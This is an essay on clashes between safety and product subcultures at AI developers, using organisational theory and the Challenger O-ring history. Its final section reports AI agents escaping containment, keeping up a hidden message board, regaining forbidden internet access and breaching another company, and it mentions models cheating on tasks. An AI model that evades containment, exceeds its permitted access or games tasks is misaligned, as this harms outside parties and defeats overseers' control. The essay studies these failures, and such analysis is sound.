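# When safety and product subcultures clash inside AI developers

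## Professional subcultures and the ones inside AI developers

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the general-purpose AI models behind products like ChatGPT. Some of their employees work mainly on finding, measuring or reducing those models' risks. These safety staff include alignment researchers, who try to make models act as people intend, as well as evaluators, safeguards engineers and ethics teams. Product staff are mainly responsible for releasing, selling and growing products. The two groups often look at the same model in the same week and disagree about whether it is ready.

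More test results would settle some of these disagreements, but not those in which the two sides differ on what counts as evidence and how far ahead to look. Sociologists and management scholars found the same pattern long before AI, in car companies, nuclear plants, hospitals and NASA, and explained much of it by subcultures. A subculture is a group within an organization whose members share working assumptions, standards of evidence and loyalties that other groups there do not. The concept can explain a bitter conflict between competent people without assuming that either side is greedy or hysterical. It needs a fairly strict definition and testing against difficult cases, because otherwise it could be applied to any workplace dispute.

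### How a model reaches its users

Researchers first train a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and code. They then train it further, using people's ratings of its answers and tasks whose results a computer can check, until it follows instructions and works through long problems. Testing starts well before training ends. Evaluators measure the model's abilities, especially those that would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, while red-teamers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Engineers add filters and monitoring. The company then decides whether to make the model available to users or start using it internally.

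Job titles vary, but the roles are similar from one developer to the next. Research leaders describe what the model can do. Safety staff present test results and give an opinion on whether the safeguards work. Product managers propose a launch date and report what competitors have released. Lawyers and policy staff advise, and one or more executives usually make the final decision.

Written rules create further roles. Anthropic's safety policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, creates a Responsible Scaling Officer to whom staff can anonymously report breaches. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a stronger check to his co-founder Elon Musk in an email that OpenAI later published. He suggested that the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity".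 By May 2024 the board had a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to draw up recommendations for the full board, Fortune (2024) reported.

Lower in the company, the product side may simply have more power. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study of AI ethics teams inside companies, reports that the product side made the final decisions. Four participants described product teams that settled ethical questions without consulting them. These are the ethics teams' own accounts, and product managers might describe the same decisions differently.

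### What makes a group a subculture

In *Three Cultures of Management* (1996), the management scholar Edgar Schein defined a culture as a set of tacit assumptions that a group shares about how the world is and ought to be. These assumptions shape what its members perceive, think and feel. They are the lowest of three levels, below espoused values, which are how the group would like to be and to appear, and daily behaviour, which is a compromise among the assumptions, the values and the demands of the situation. Schein had heard many executives tell subordinates to act as a team and remind them, in the same sentence, that they were all competing for the boss's job.

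Much of the documentary record on AI developers is weaker evidence of their assumptions than it looks, because a charter or a safety framework (a developer's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards) is direct evidence only of espoused values. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 90% for a strong speak-up culture, based on written promises about anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Those promises may be good, but to learn whether people at Anthropic actually speak up, someone would have to observe what happens when they do.

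According to Schein, subcultures form where people share training or a run of successes, which can happen within a department or at a given rank. A department's subculture shows in its vocabulary. "Marketing" means product development to an engineer, market research to a product manager and merchandising to a salesman, and when the three disagree, they tend to blame one another's personalities. "Safety" probably causes similar trouble at an AI developer. An alignment researcher may use it to mean that a model pursues the goals people intended, a content moderator that it produces no abusive content, and a security engineer that nobody can steal it.

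Some subcultures extend far beyond any one employer. Van Maanen and Barley (1982), in *Occupational Communities*, a report that became a book chapter in 1984, set out to explain these. They observed that ethnographers would call a man who repairs cars at Joe's Garage a "mechanic", while organization researchers would call him an "employee", and that the two words lead to different explanations of what he does. Their definition of an occupational community has four parts. Its members

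- consider themselves to be doing the same sort of work;
- identify with that work, more or less positively;
- share values, norms and perspectives that extend beyond it;
- have social relationships that mix work and leisure.

Members of a professional community draw its boundary themselves, so two people with the same job title can belong to different communities. Van Maanen and Barley gave the example of their own discipline, where two schools of theorists both called themselves sociologists but rarely cited each other except to attack. They also concluded, "What is deviant organizationally may be occupationally correct." In a safety dispute, a researcher who argues against a launch date can look disloyal to a manager, while peers in the field see the same argument as the minimum that the work requires.

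A subculture in this sense differs from a team, which managers can abolish. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and moved the remaining members into other research, as Fortune reported. Nobody had to change their mind about risk as a result. A subculture also differs from a faction, which unites people behind an aim in a particular fight. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). A majority that large almost certainly included people who worked on safety. A profession controls who may practise, usually through a licence and an enforceable code, and AI safety has no such controls.

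In a 1983 article on General Motors, Joanne Martin and Caren Siehl distinguished three types of subculture by how they relate to the company's values. An enhancing subculture holds those values more fervently than the rest of the company. An orthogonal one accepts them and adds unrelated values of its own. A counterculture opposes them. Their main example of a counterculture was the GM division under John DeLorean, who used stories and rituals to ridicule the deference and team loyalty that GM prized. Martin and Siehl called the relationship between the counterculture and the company an uneasy symbiosis. DeLorean eventually left GM in disfavor.

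Because these labels describe a relationship, a group's label can change even if its opinions don't. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that "safety should be a first-class requirement", in a message that *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces. An early OpenAI researcher who wanted great caution before any release was defending the organization's declared values, perhaps with unusual zeal. Platformer wrote that after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI prioritized speed and came to resemble an ordinary venture-backed startup. The same researcher, with the same opinions, now belonged to a counterculture. This may help explain why the two sides at OpenAI have given such different accounts of who changed.

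### Operators, engineers and executives

Schein described three subcultures in organizations. Operators do the daily work, such as running a nuclear plant or flying a plane. They know that surprises will come however good the rules are, and they rely on trust and constant communication to handle them. Engineers, by whom Schein meant the designers of any core technology, like abstract problems and elegant solutions, and prefer systems that run without people. One belief he ascribed to them is "that which is possible should be done". Executives focus above all on financial survival, which they experience as perpetual war with competitors. Engineers and executives both take their standards from peers in other companies, so a reform that depends on one enlightened manager tends to disappear when a successor arrives.

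Schein insisted that each culture is "valid" from its own point of view. Executives, for example, are supposed to worry about money. The damage comes when one group mistakes another's competent behaviour for failure. At a large car company, a product team learned to report design problems as soon as they arose, because a change to the chassis might affect the weight, then the tyres, then the noise. Senior managers saw many early problems, concluded that the team was "out of control" and ordered it to recover. The team finished well ahead of schedule and at considerably lower cost. Management took the credit for restoring order and disbanded the team. A safety group that gets better at finding flaws in a model runs the same risk, because a rising count of known problems looks like a worse product to people outside the group.

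Schein's three cultures (operators, engineers and executives) apply only partly to AI developers, since none of them is specifically a safety or product culture. Engineers show concern for safety by favoring overdesign and backup systems, and operators show it by staying alert to what the designers missed. The dispute that most resembles a fight over a release is the one between engineers and executives, "a constant battle of how good is good enough". An alignment researcher has an engineer's training and habits of mind, and probably has more in common with a colleague who makes models more capable than with an ethicist at the same company. The closest equivalent to operators may be the people who watch models in use and deal with abuse reports, and they feature little in public arguments about AI safety.

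Schein also limited his description of executives to those who rose through the ranks. He thought founders hold different assumptions and can often keep a broader focus. Altman and the heads of several other leading developers are founders, so explaining their decisions in purely financial terms would go beyond what Schein claimed.

In 1967, Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch gave the classic reason to doubt that a well-run company has a single culture. They compared six industrial organizations using questionnaires and interviews with senior executives, according to a summary by the podcast Talking About Organizations. In each company they looked at sales, production and research, which deal respectively with a market, technical and economic constraints, and a science. They measured how much the departments differed (differentiation) and how well they worked together (integration). The most economically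 successful organizations had both. The blogger Antoine Buteau lists four ways departments could differ: the formality of their structure, their orientation toward tasks or relationships, their time horizons, and their goals.

On this view, a research department that thinks like a sales department is doing its job badly, and so is a safety team that has adopted the product team's sense of urgency. But Lawrence and Lorsch studied only six organizations and defined success as economic performance. A company can integrate its departments very profitably around a decision that turns out to be dangerous. Their study supports the claim that differences between departments are not a defect in themselves, but it did not measure whether the right differences would have prevented an accident.

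AI developers also face a complication that the six organizations lacked. Sales teams get feedback from the market every day, and research teams get it from their experiments. A safety team deals with a model's possible harms, so it gets very little feedback until something goes wrong, and the worst outcomes on its list may never have happened anywhere. This puts the team in a weaker position in any meeting where people argue from numbers.

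### The groups inside AI developers

In 2019, according to press accounts, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a message about rival "tribes" inside the company. This suggests that he saw a division well before the public quarrels of 2023 and 2024, but the word alone doesn't establish what the groups disagreed about. At least five groups recur in accounts of AI developers, so a division into two tribes would be too simple.

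| Group | Time horizon | Measure of success | Evidence that persuades | Loyalties outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability researchers | The next model or two, and for some the automation of AI research itself | New abilities, better scores | Benchmarks and training results | Machine-learning researchers, including those at rival companies |
| Safety staff working on alignment and dangerous abilities | Runs on to models that do not yet exist | Risks found, understood or reduced | Experiments on models, and arguments about what stronger ones could do | The AI safety community and its forums |
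| Ethics staff | Harm to people now | Changes made to a product before launch | Documented harms and the accounts of people affected | Academic ethics research, affected communities |
| Product staff | The next launch | Use, revenue, satisfied customers | Usage data and tests with users | Customers, and a career across the software industry |
| Executives | The company's survival and its position against rivals | Growth, and the mission as they understand it | Financial figures, competitors' moves | Investors, boards, other chief executives |

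These contrasts are tendencies with many exceptions, and the evidence for them is uneven. Interview studies cover the ethics staff fairly well, but product staff appear mostly in other people's descriptions, which is a reason to be careful with claims about what they believe.

**Safety staff** come closest to an occupational community in Van Maanen and Barley's sense. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the wider AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues. That community has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present choices. Ahmed and colleagues studied its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found tight networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk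 of intellectual monoculture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* is friendlier but makes a similar complaint, that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its weaknesses.

This gives safety staff standards that did not come from an employer. It also means their confidence may partly reflect how often they hear one another. Not everyone with a safety job belongs to this community. An engineer who joined a safeguards team from fraud detection at a bank may never have read the forums.

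**Ethics staff** fall under the broad definition of safety staff but often have little else in common with their alignment colleagues. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces the two fields to different origins. AI safety formed around alignment and fears about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to match people across most kinds of work. AI ethics grew from older research on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum when deployed systems did visible, documented harm. Bo and colleagues cite a classification by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh in which relations between the camps range from radical confrontation through disengagement and compartmentalized coexistence to critical bridging.

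Bo and colleagues then asked 93 researchers from both fields what they accept as evidence, and interviewed 17. Nearly everyone agreed that research with human subjects is valuable, but the technical researchers valued it less than the others did and collaborated less across disciplines. Many technically minded participants still criticized their own side's habits, and one interviewee complained that "People have this obsession with a single metric." About 71% of the survey sample worked in universities and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, so the study describes the communities from which developers recruit, not what happens to those preferences after a few years inside a company.

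Two other interview studies did look inside companies, and they found that ethics staff were at a disadvantage for reasons that had little to do with philosophy. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), researchers interviewed 25 ethics workers at technology companies and observed industry workshops. Companies rewarded people by metrics tied to frequent product innovation, while the results of ethics interventions were hard to prove or quantify because a harm that never occurred doesn't show up in a quarterly review. Participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* described the practical consequences. Some product teams gave testing infrastructure low priority, and one participant recalled teams that gave ethics staff no access to a version of the system matching the one customers would use. With few resources and a launch date approaching, ethics staff limited their work to the highest priorities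 and negotiated over what had to be ready in time.

Concern about catastrophe does not distinguish safety staff very well from capability researchers at frontier AI companies. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every participant at a frontier company had engaged with scenarios in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves, and all reported regular internal discussion of them. One said that the company's leaders knew of the worries and "talk openly about them". Several academics had hardly considered the possibility, and one said the subject could cost a researcher funding. The company participants also described workplaces geared to rapid capability development, with massive commercial incentives. Safety staff and capability researchers differ more clearly over what their concern obliges them to do when a model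 is nearly ready.

Product staff probably form a weaker occupational community than alignment researchers do. Software product managers have a common vocabulary and move between companies, but it is harder to identify shared moral convictions that they bring from outside. Their shared assumptions seem to come mostly from the job, through contact with customers, launch dates, and the metrics that determine their pay. If so, the two sides in a release dispute are different kinds of group. Reassigning a product manager to a safety team might change that person's outlook within a year, but moving a committed alignment researcher to a product team would have less effect, because the peers whose respect matters to the researcher would still be elsewhere.

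**Executives** have to choose between the other subcultures, and Schein's work suggests why they may do so with poor information. He wrote that chief executives come to assume subordinates tell them what they want to hear, and so increasingly trust their own judgement. Platformer described a cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter in which executives hired idealistic people to build safeguards, gave them priority for a while, lost enthusiasm as commercial incentives took over, and gradually cut the team's funding. When members protested in public, the company dissolved the team in a reorganization and announced that its work was now everyone's responsibility. This is a journalist's generalization from cases he had covered, so it would miss any company where the safeguards team kept its budget and nobody had reason to contact a reporter.

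### How each side sees itself

Product staff and the executives who back them have a better case than their critics usually admit. An unreleased model helps nobody. Frontier research is also extremely expensive. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, and a laboratory without revenue or investors would have little influence on how the technology develops. Another argument is that gradual release teaches a developer about risks it could not have found in-house. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, has accused the company of using a version of this argument to favour release unless the evidence of danger is incontrovertible. To product staff, a safety team can look like a group that can block their work but has no customers of its own. One participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* reported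 that product teams resented ethics staff who came to tell them "what's right on our platform". People who have spent a year on a product generally believe that they understand its users, so their resentment is not evidence that they are indifferent to harm.

OpenAI rejects the idea that it has traded safety for growth. When current and former employees published an open letter in June 2024, a spokeswoman said in a statement quoted by Platformer that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and welcomed rigorous debate.

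Safety staff tend to see themselves as the people still doing what the company was set up to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher and an organizer of that letter, said the company's people were "recklessly racing to be the first there". In the safety staff's view, whoever builds the technology is responsible for being cautious because outsiders cannot inspect it, and waiting for proof of harm defeats the purpose when the harm might be irreversible. But such claims are hard to check in advance. Platformer's writer sympathised with people who warn about problems before they happen, but found that the letter lacked specifics and that the larger hypotheses were untestable, at least in 2024. The signatories replied that confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more.

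The safety and product camps can both quote OpenAI's founders. In the emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk in the spring of 2015 that if advanced AI was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed startup-like pay for the people who built it. He wrote later that safety should be a first-class requirement. Caution, competition and equity were all present before OpenAI had any employees, so neither camp invented its version of the mission afterwards.

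### Cases that strain the categories

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. The method owes much to alignment research, and it became a standard step in making chatbots agreeable to use. An alignment researcher who improves it is counted as safety staff, but her work makes the product better and helps it sell, and may also make the model safer.

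Shared assumptions, standards of evidence and loyalties define a subculture, so an employee's tasks do not determine which one she belongs to. Better indicators are what she would do with a worrying but ambiguous test result a week before launch, and whose good opinion she would mind losing. This makes subcultures hard to study, because they do not appear on an organization chart and the number of people on a company's safety teams is a poor measure of the size of its safety subculture. The reasoning can also become circular. If an observer assigns people to the safety subculture because they objected to a release, the subculture cannot then explain why they objected. The evidence of membership has to come from before the dispute, such as where people trained, what they read and which colleagues they turned to.

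Joshua Achiam's career at OpenAI shows that a person can stop belonging to a subculture while still working at the same company. In posts from November 2023, Achiam (2023) recalled being a strong "No" whenever commercialization was discussed in 2019, because he was extremely concerned about what the incentives would do to the company. At the time he believed that AGI should be thoroughly "derisked" before almost any use, and he imagined a path of pure scientific research. In 2023 he still worked at OpenAI but described those views in the past tense. He also volunteered that he had a financial interest in the company and that readers could take his thoughts with a grain of salt. He may have learned something from four years of releases, or the company's success and his share in it may have weakened his objection. Readers can't tell which from the posts, and he may not be able to tell either.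 Equity also gives safety staff and product staff a common interest, whatever else divides them.

Anthropic is the hardest case, because its founders came from the safety side of OpenAI and left after disagreements about the company's direction. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had wanted OpenAI's charter to include a "merge and assist" clause, under which the company would stop competing with any developer that came closer to building AGI safely and give that developer its resources. Tech Brew, summarising reporting by the New Yorker in April 2026, called this his top safety demand at the time of Microsoft's 2019 investment. In Martin and Siehl's terms, a counterculture left and became a dominant culture. Safety staff at Anthropic should then be an enhancing subculture, people who hold the official values a little more strongly than everyone else.

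However, Anthropic also sells models and competes with the company its founders left. Schein's account predicts that the role of chief executive will shape whoever holds it, because a chief executive answers to investors and watches rivals, whatever he believed as a researcher. But Schein makes an exception for founders, and Amodei, who once argued for restraint inside someone else's company, now heads one he co-founded. Only decisions where safety was expensive would show whether being chief executive or being a founder influences him more.

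Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allows for the possibility that the safety leadership could be at fault. It commits the company to providing a way for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct to reach members of the board. These complaints need someone willing to make them, and Lawrence and Lorsch's finding gives some cause for concern about that. They found value in departments that really think differently, and a company that recruits heavily from one close community may have less of that difference than its organization chart suggests. If nearly everyone already considers themselves to be on the side of safety, colleagues may treat an employee's warning that a release is unsafe as a disagreement about tactics.

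## How warning signs come to be accepted as normal

People who share a profession can look at the same evidence and wrongly agree that a risk is acceptable. NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its solid rocket boosters. NASA's engineers and managers had known for more than four years that hot gas could damage those seals in flight. They had inspected the boosters after each mission, discussed what they found and kept launching shuttles.

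The sociologist Diane Vaughan started studying the Challenger accident because she thought it was a case of misconduct, as she recounted in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). The official investigation had accused NASA managers of breaking rules, so she closely examined three of the most controversial alleged violations. Thirteen months into the project, she discovered that all three complied with NASA's own rules. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, attributed the accident to mistake rather than misconduct.

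### What the deviance was

Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance, as normal, of results that once counted as warnings. In her account, the original deviation was technical, since the seals did not behave as designed. Engineers treated the damage as a sign of danger, analysed it, and concluded that a certain amount was acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, that amount became a precedent. Readers often take "deviance" to mean that people ignored procedures. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for example, explains the concept as departures from norms, "in this instance, safety protocols", becoming ingrained in an organization.

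Accepting warning signs as normal differs from rule-breaking because the participants believe they are following the rules. A technician who skips an inspection and signs the form anyway knows he is breaking a rule. NASA's staff held the required reviews and signed the required papers, and only outsiders looking back called the result deviant. Negligence doesn't describe it well either, because a negligent organization fails to look for problems, while NASA and its contractor measured the damage to thousandths of an inch.

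Ordinary learning from experience is much harder to separate from normalization. Anyone who operates a new machine has to revise some of their early expectations, and if NASA had grounded the shuttle after every surprise, it would never have flown. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in engineers' pre-launch charts, and compared the flights to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words in charts for other parts of the shuttle. According to a NASA document written before the first flight, some risk would remain after engineers had done everything they could, and they had to decide each time whether to accept it, so the phrase showed that they had followed the procedure.

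Asking which results the accepted explanation rules out helps distinguish learning from normalization. Engineers who have learned why a seal erodes can name in advance a result that would prove them wrong, and they stop when they see it. A group that is normalizing the damage moves the limit after each surprise and relies largely on the last flight's safe return in place of an explanation. But a half-finished explanation can feel complete to the people who worked on it, and the O-ring engineers had one for most of the period.

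### The O-rings, 1977 to 1985

Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster from steel segments. Two O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and putty was supposed to keep the burning gas away from them. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Both expected the pressure at ignition to push the metal parts of the joint together, and counted on the second ring if the first failed.

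A 1977 test contradicted part of this. Engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure, and the joint opened instead of closing. Thiokol's engineers reported the result to the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, but did not think the opening would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed. That October he wrote that "no change" to the design was unacceptable and recommended altering the joint. Ray also drafted two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The second called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to Miller.

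In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for full-scale tests of the joint. The shuttle program answered that the tests already done or under way were enough. That November NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R. According to the Presidential Commission, this category covered parts with a backup where the failure of both could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once pressure in the booster passed about 40% of the expected maximum.

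The first damage in flight came on the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981, when gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches (about 1.3 millimetres). Staff did not report this at the top-level review before the next flight or enter it in Marshall's system for tracking problems. Thiokol suspected holes in the putty and began testing different ways of applying it. No one later found deeper erosion on a primary ring between booster segments, but damage became more frequent and affected more parts of the joints, and NASA formally widened its limits to allow for it.

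By December 1982, more tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that they could not rely on the second ring after the joint opened. They reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. Shuttle rules required a design that could survive one failure, so the booster now needed a waiver. NASA approved it on 28 March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. Two NASA managers told the Presidential Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed for headquarters, denied any connection between the waiver and the flight and recalled the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

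NASA's reclassification officially recorded that the backup seal might not work, but most of the people responsible for the booster still believed that it usually would. Glynn Lunney, who had been involved in the waiver as a shuttle program manager, testified that he still expected two working seals except when the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Documents at both Thiokol and Marshall went on listing the joint as 1R long afterwards.

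After a flight in February 1984, inspectors found eroded rings on both boosters. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and in the laboratory a ring with simulated damage 0.095 inches deep still held pressure. On that basis, the erosion was recorded in Marshall's tracking system as "not a constraint to future launches". On 30 March, NASA's top-level review approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur. NASA now permitted a certain amount of erosion, although the original design had allowed for none. The margin between the worst damage Thiokol had calculated and the worst it had tested was 0.005 inches.

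Two engineers put their doubts about this reasoning in writing. Keith Coates at Marshall called Thiokol's plan for resolving the problem "very weak". George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the one on the Air Force's Titan rocket, whose good record NASA cited as a reason for confidence.

Engineers also worked out part of the cause. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. By early 1984 Miller at Marshall and Brian Russell at Thiokol both suspected that this check was disturbing the putty, and the Commission's figures supported them. Inspectors found only one problem in the joints between segments in the first nine flights, when most of the checks used lower pressures. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, they found gas leakage or erosion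 in those joints on more than half of the missions. The check was probably helping to damage the seals, but NASA kept using the higher pressure.

NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the seals in April 1984. Thiokol sent a plan the following month, but the final answer came only at a briefing in August 1985. By then the evidence was considerably worse. After a cold launch in January 1985, soot had passed a primary O-ring and heat had reached the ring behind it. Eight of the nine flights in 1985 returned with some sign of heat on a booster O-ring.

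On a flight in April 1985, a primary seal failed and gas eroded the secondary one. The Presidential Commission recorded that NASA responded in July with a launch constraint, an official status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. In a 31 July memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to the company's vice president of engineering to make sure management was "fully aware" of the problem. His colleague Arnold Thompson warned that some of the long-term fixes would take several years and urged simple measures to reduce the risk in the meantime.

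NASA's booster manager waived the launch constraint before each of the remaining flights that year. This angered members of the Commission, who understood "waive" to mean "ignore". Vaughan learned that a constraint at NASA triggered an extra review before launch, and that a waiver was a signed document recording the review and allowing an exception. The manager had followed the procedure while the shuttle flew with a seal problem that nobody had fixed.

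Vaughan's correction of the Commission is convincing on the waivers but less complete on the early objections. She showed that the Commission had made Ray's 1977 memo sound like a rejection of the whole design, when he had listed ways to make it acceptable, and that he later joined the team that carried some of them out. She also found that both Ray and Boisjoly considered the boosters an acceptable risk until the eve of the launch. But the 1979 memo is hard to read as routine, and in 1984 Ray was still disputing Thiokol's measurements of how far the joint opened. Engineers at the two organizations had agreed that the shuttle could fly, but they still disagreed about how the joint behaved, and the independent tests requested to settle the dispute did not finish until after the accident.

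That unfinished argument was about geometry, and the analyses of the backup seal that NASA and Thiokol did in 1982 and 1983 didn't consider how temperature affected the rubber's ability to spring back. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and Challenger's was at 31. Contractor engineers objected to the cold the night before the launch, but managers went ahead. All 24 earlier flights had returned, but none had tested the seals in similar conditions.

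### The culture of production

Vaughan argued that NASA's working groups, though careful, came to believe that the joint was safe enough through a repeated cycle of damage, analysis, acceptance and successful flight. She argued that this cycle seemed reasonable because of a "culture of production", a shared understanding that compromises between cost, schedule and safety are a normal part of engineering. That understanding came from outside the booster group as well as inside it.

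Part of this acceptance came from politics. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle program and judged the agency by its efficiency. NASA's leaders sped up the launch schedule to protect their funding, and a scientific agency began to work more like a production line. The rest came from the engineering profession, where people learn to expect limited money, deadlines and a chain of command, and to look for a solution that is good enough. Vaughan found that managers and engineers had made the decisions together, though she had expected managers to care about the schedule and engineers to defend safety. A NASA manager told her, "We are all engineers by training". The engineers who opposed the final launch had written many of the analyses that justified the earlier ones.

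Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her book's conclusion that "engineers and managers together developed a definition of the situation" that allowed them to continue as if nothing was wrong, even as they kept seeing evidence of a problem.

Receiving the evidence one flight at a time helped the engineers to do this. Outsiders who read the whole history after the accident saw a clear trend. To the engineers, some signals were mixed, because several undamaged flights followed a fix. Others were weak, because the cause looked unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, the engineers grew used to it, and each new case seemed less important.

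Competing problems drew attention away from the O-rings. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes, because without them the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. NASA's vocabulary also weakened warnings. When people at NASA wanted to alarm one another, they talked about having "a bad day". Boisjoly instead warned of "catastrophe", the official label for a category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts, so his colleagues did not find the warning especially alarming.

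An AI developer has several of these conditions, including competition for money and a crowded schedule. Vaughan's findings are also a reason not to be reassured just because safety and capability researchers agree. But the engineers she described had specialized skills that tied their identity and loyalty to their employer. Alignment researchers with peers outside the company are probably slower to adopt its idea of what is normal, though the whole alignment community may come to accept a warning sign at the same time.

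### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment and broke into some of OpenAI's systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. The June alert comes from *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), a news article about the longer technical report that OpenAI released the same day.

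| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn of the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
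| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service | Security staff made repairs and rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed |
| 19–21 July | A new alert about suspicious activity | Staff began stopping the evaluations, connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach and disclosed it |

The intrusion into Hugging Face took place between the events in the last two rows, beginning around 10 July. The repairs had cleared the message board, but the agents rebuilt it and regained internet access on 8 July, the same day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible.

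*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) counts seven weeks between the agents' first message on 12 May and the outage on 4 July. People's response should be measured from a later date, because OpenAI has not said that anyone noticed the first message. The team that saw the activity in late May had about five weeks before the outage and about six before the intrusion.

OpenAI has only partly explained why the late-May observation did not go further. It said that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, and that it was still reviewing the processes involved. It has not explained what the team made of its own observation or whether the team told anyone. The security staff treated the outage as a security incident and fixed weaknesses they could identify. OpenAI said the broader implications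 for containing and aligning the models "were not yet understood" at that point.

In the news article *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) wrote that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. Some employees knew, but whether OpenAI did depends on who has to know something before a company does. Divided work hides information, which Vaughan called structural secrecy, and this may explain much of the gap between what those employees knew and what the company knew.

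OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it responded to early signs and escalated them had contributed to the incident. It said in its blog post that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report, as Sabin quoted it, has "could have". By writing "should", OpenAI conceded that the staff had enough information to act, which "could" leaves open.

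### Normalization, or a warning overruled

Lemieux and Abouzeid concluded that normalization of deviance "remains a hypothesis" for this case. They argued that one episode cannot show repeated acceptance, and that the decision history is too short to test the idea. They preferred safety researcher Barry Turner's concept of an incubation period, during which warnings accumulate unrecognized.

Their caution is justified, although OpenAI's staff made more than one decision during this single episode. They let the work continue after the late-May sighting, again after the June alert, and again after the July repairs. Seven weeks is much shorter than the shuttle's record, but normalization depends more on repeated human judgements than on years, and a company that runs tests continuously can make many such judgements in a month. The published history doesn't show any link between these judgements,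 whereas at NASA the acceptance of one damaged ring set the standard for the next. Nobody has shown that the on-call staff in June knew about the May observation, let alone that they were reassured because no harm had followed it.

The June decision is the closest match to Vaughan's concept. People received an alert, investigated, found the cause and judged that the work could go on. The comparison with the O-rings would be apt if they reasoned that models often look for shortcuts and that this was another example. They could have grown used to such behaviour, since OpenAI described cheating on tasks as a long-standing problem in AI systems and said that most of it consists of simple shortcuts. But OpenAI's post does not give the responders' reasons, and they may just as well have misread the alert.

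The July repairs fit less well. A fix followed by several quiet weeks might have falsely reassured people, as NASA's fixes did, but OpenAI's staff had hardly any quiet period before the intrusion. They seem to have solved the problem they could see, a broken and insecure service, without recognizing the models' behaviour as a second problem. Vaughan's engineers all knew about the recurring damage and had agreed on what it meant. OpenAI's leaders, by the company's account, did not know about a central part of the evidence, so they could not have grown used to it.

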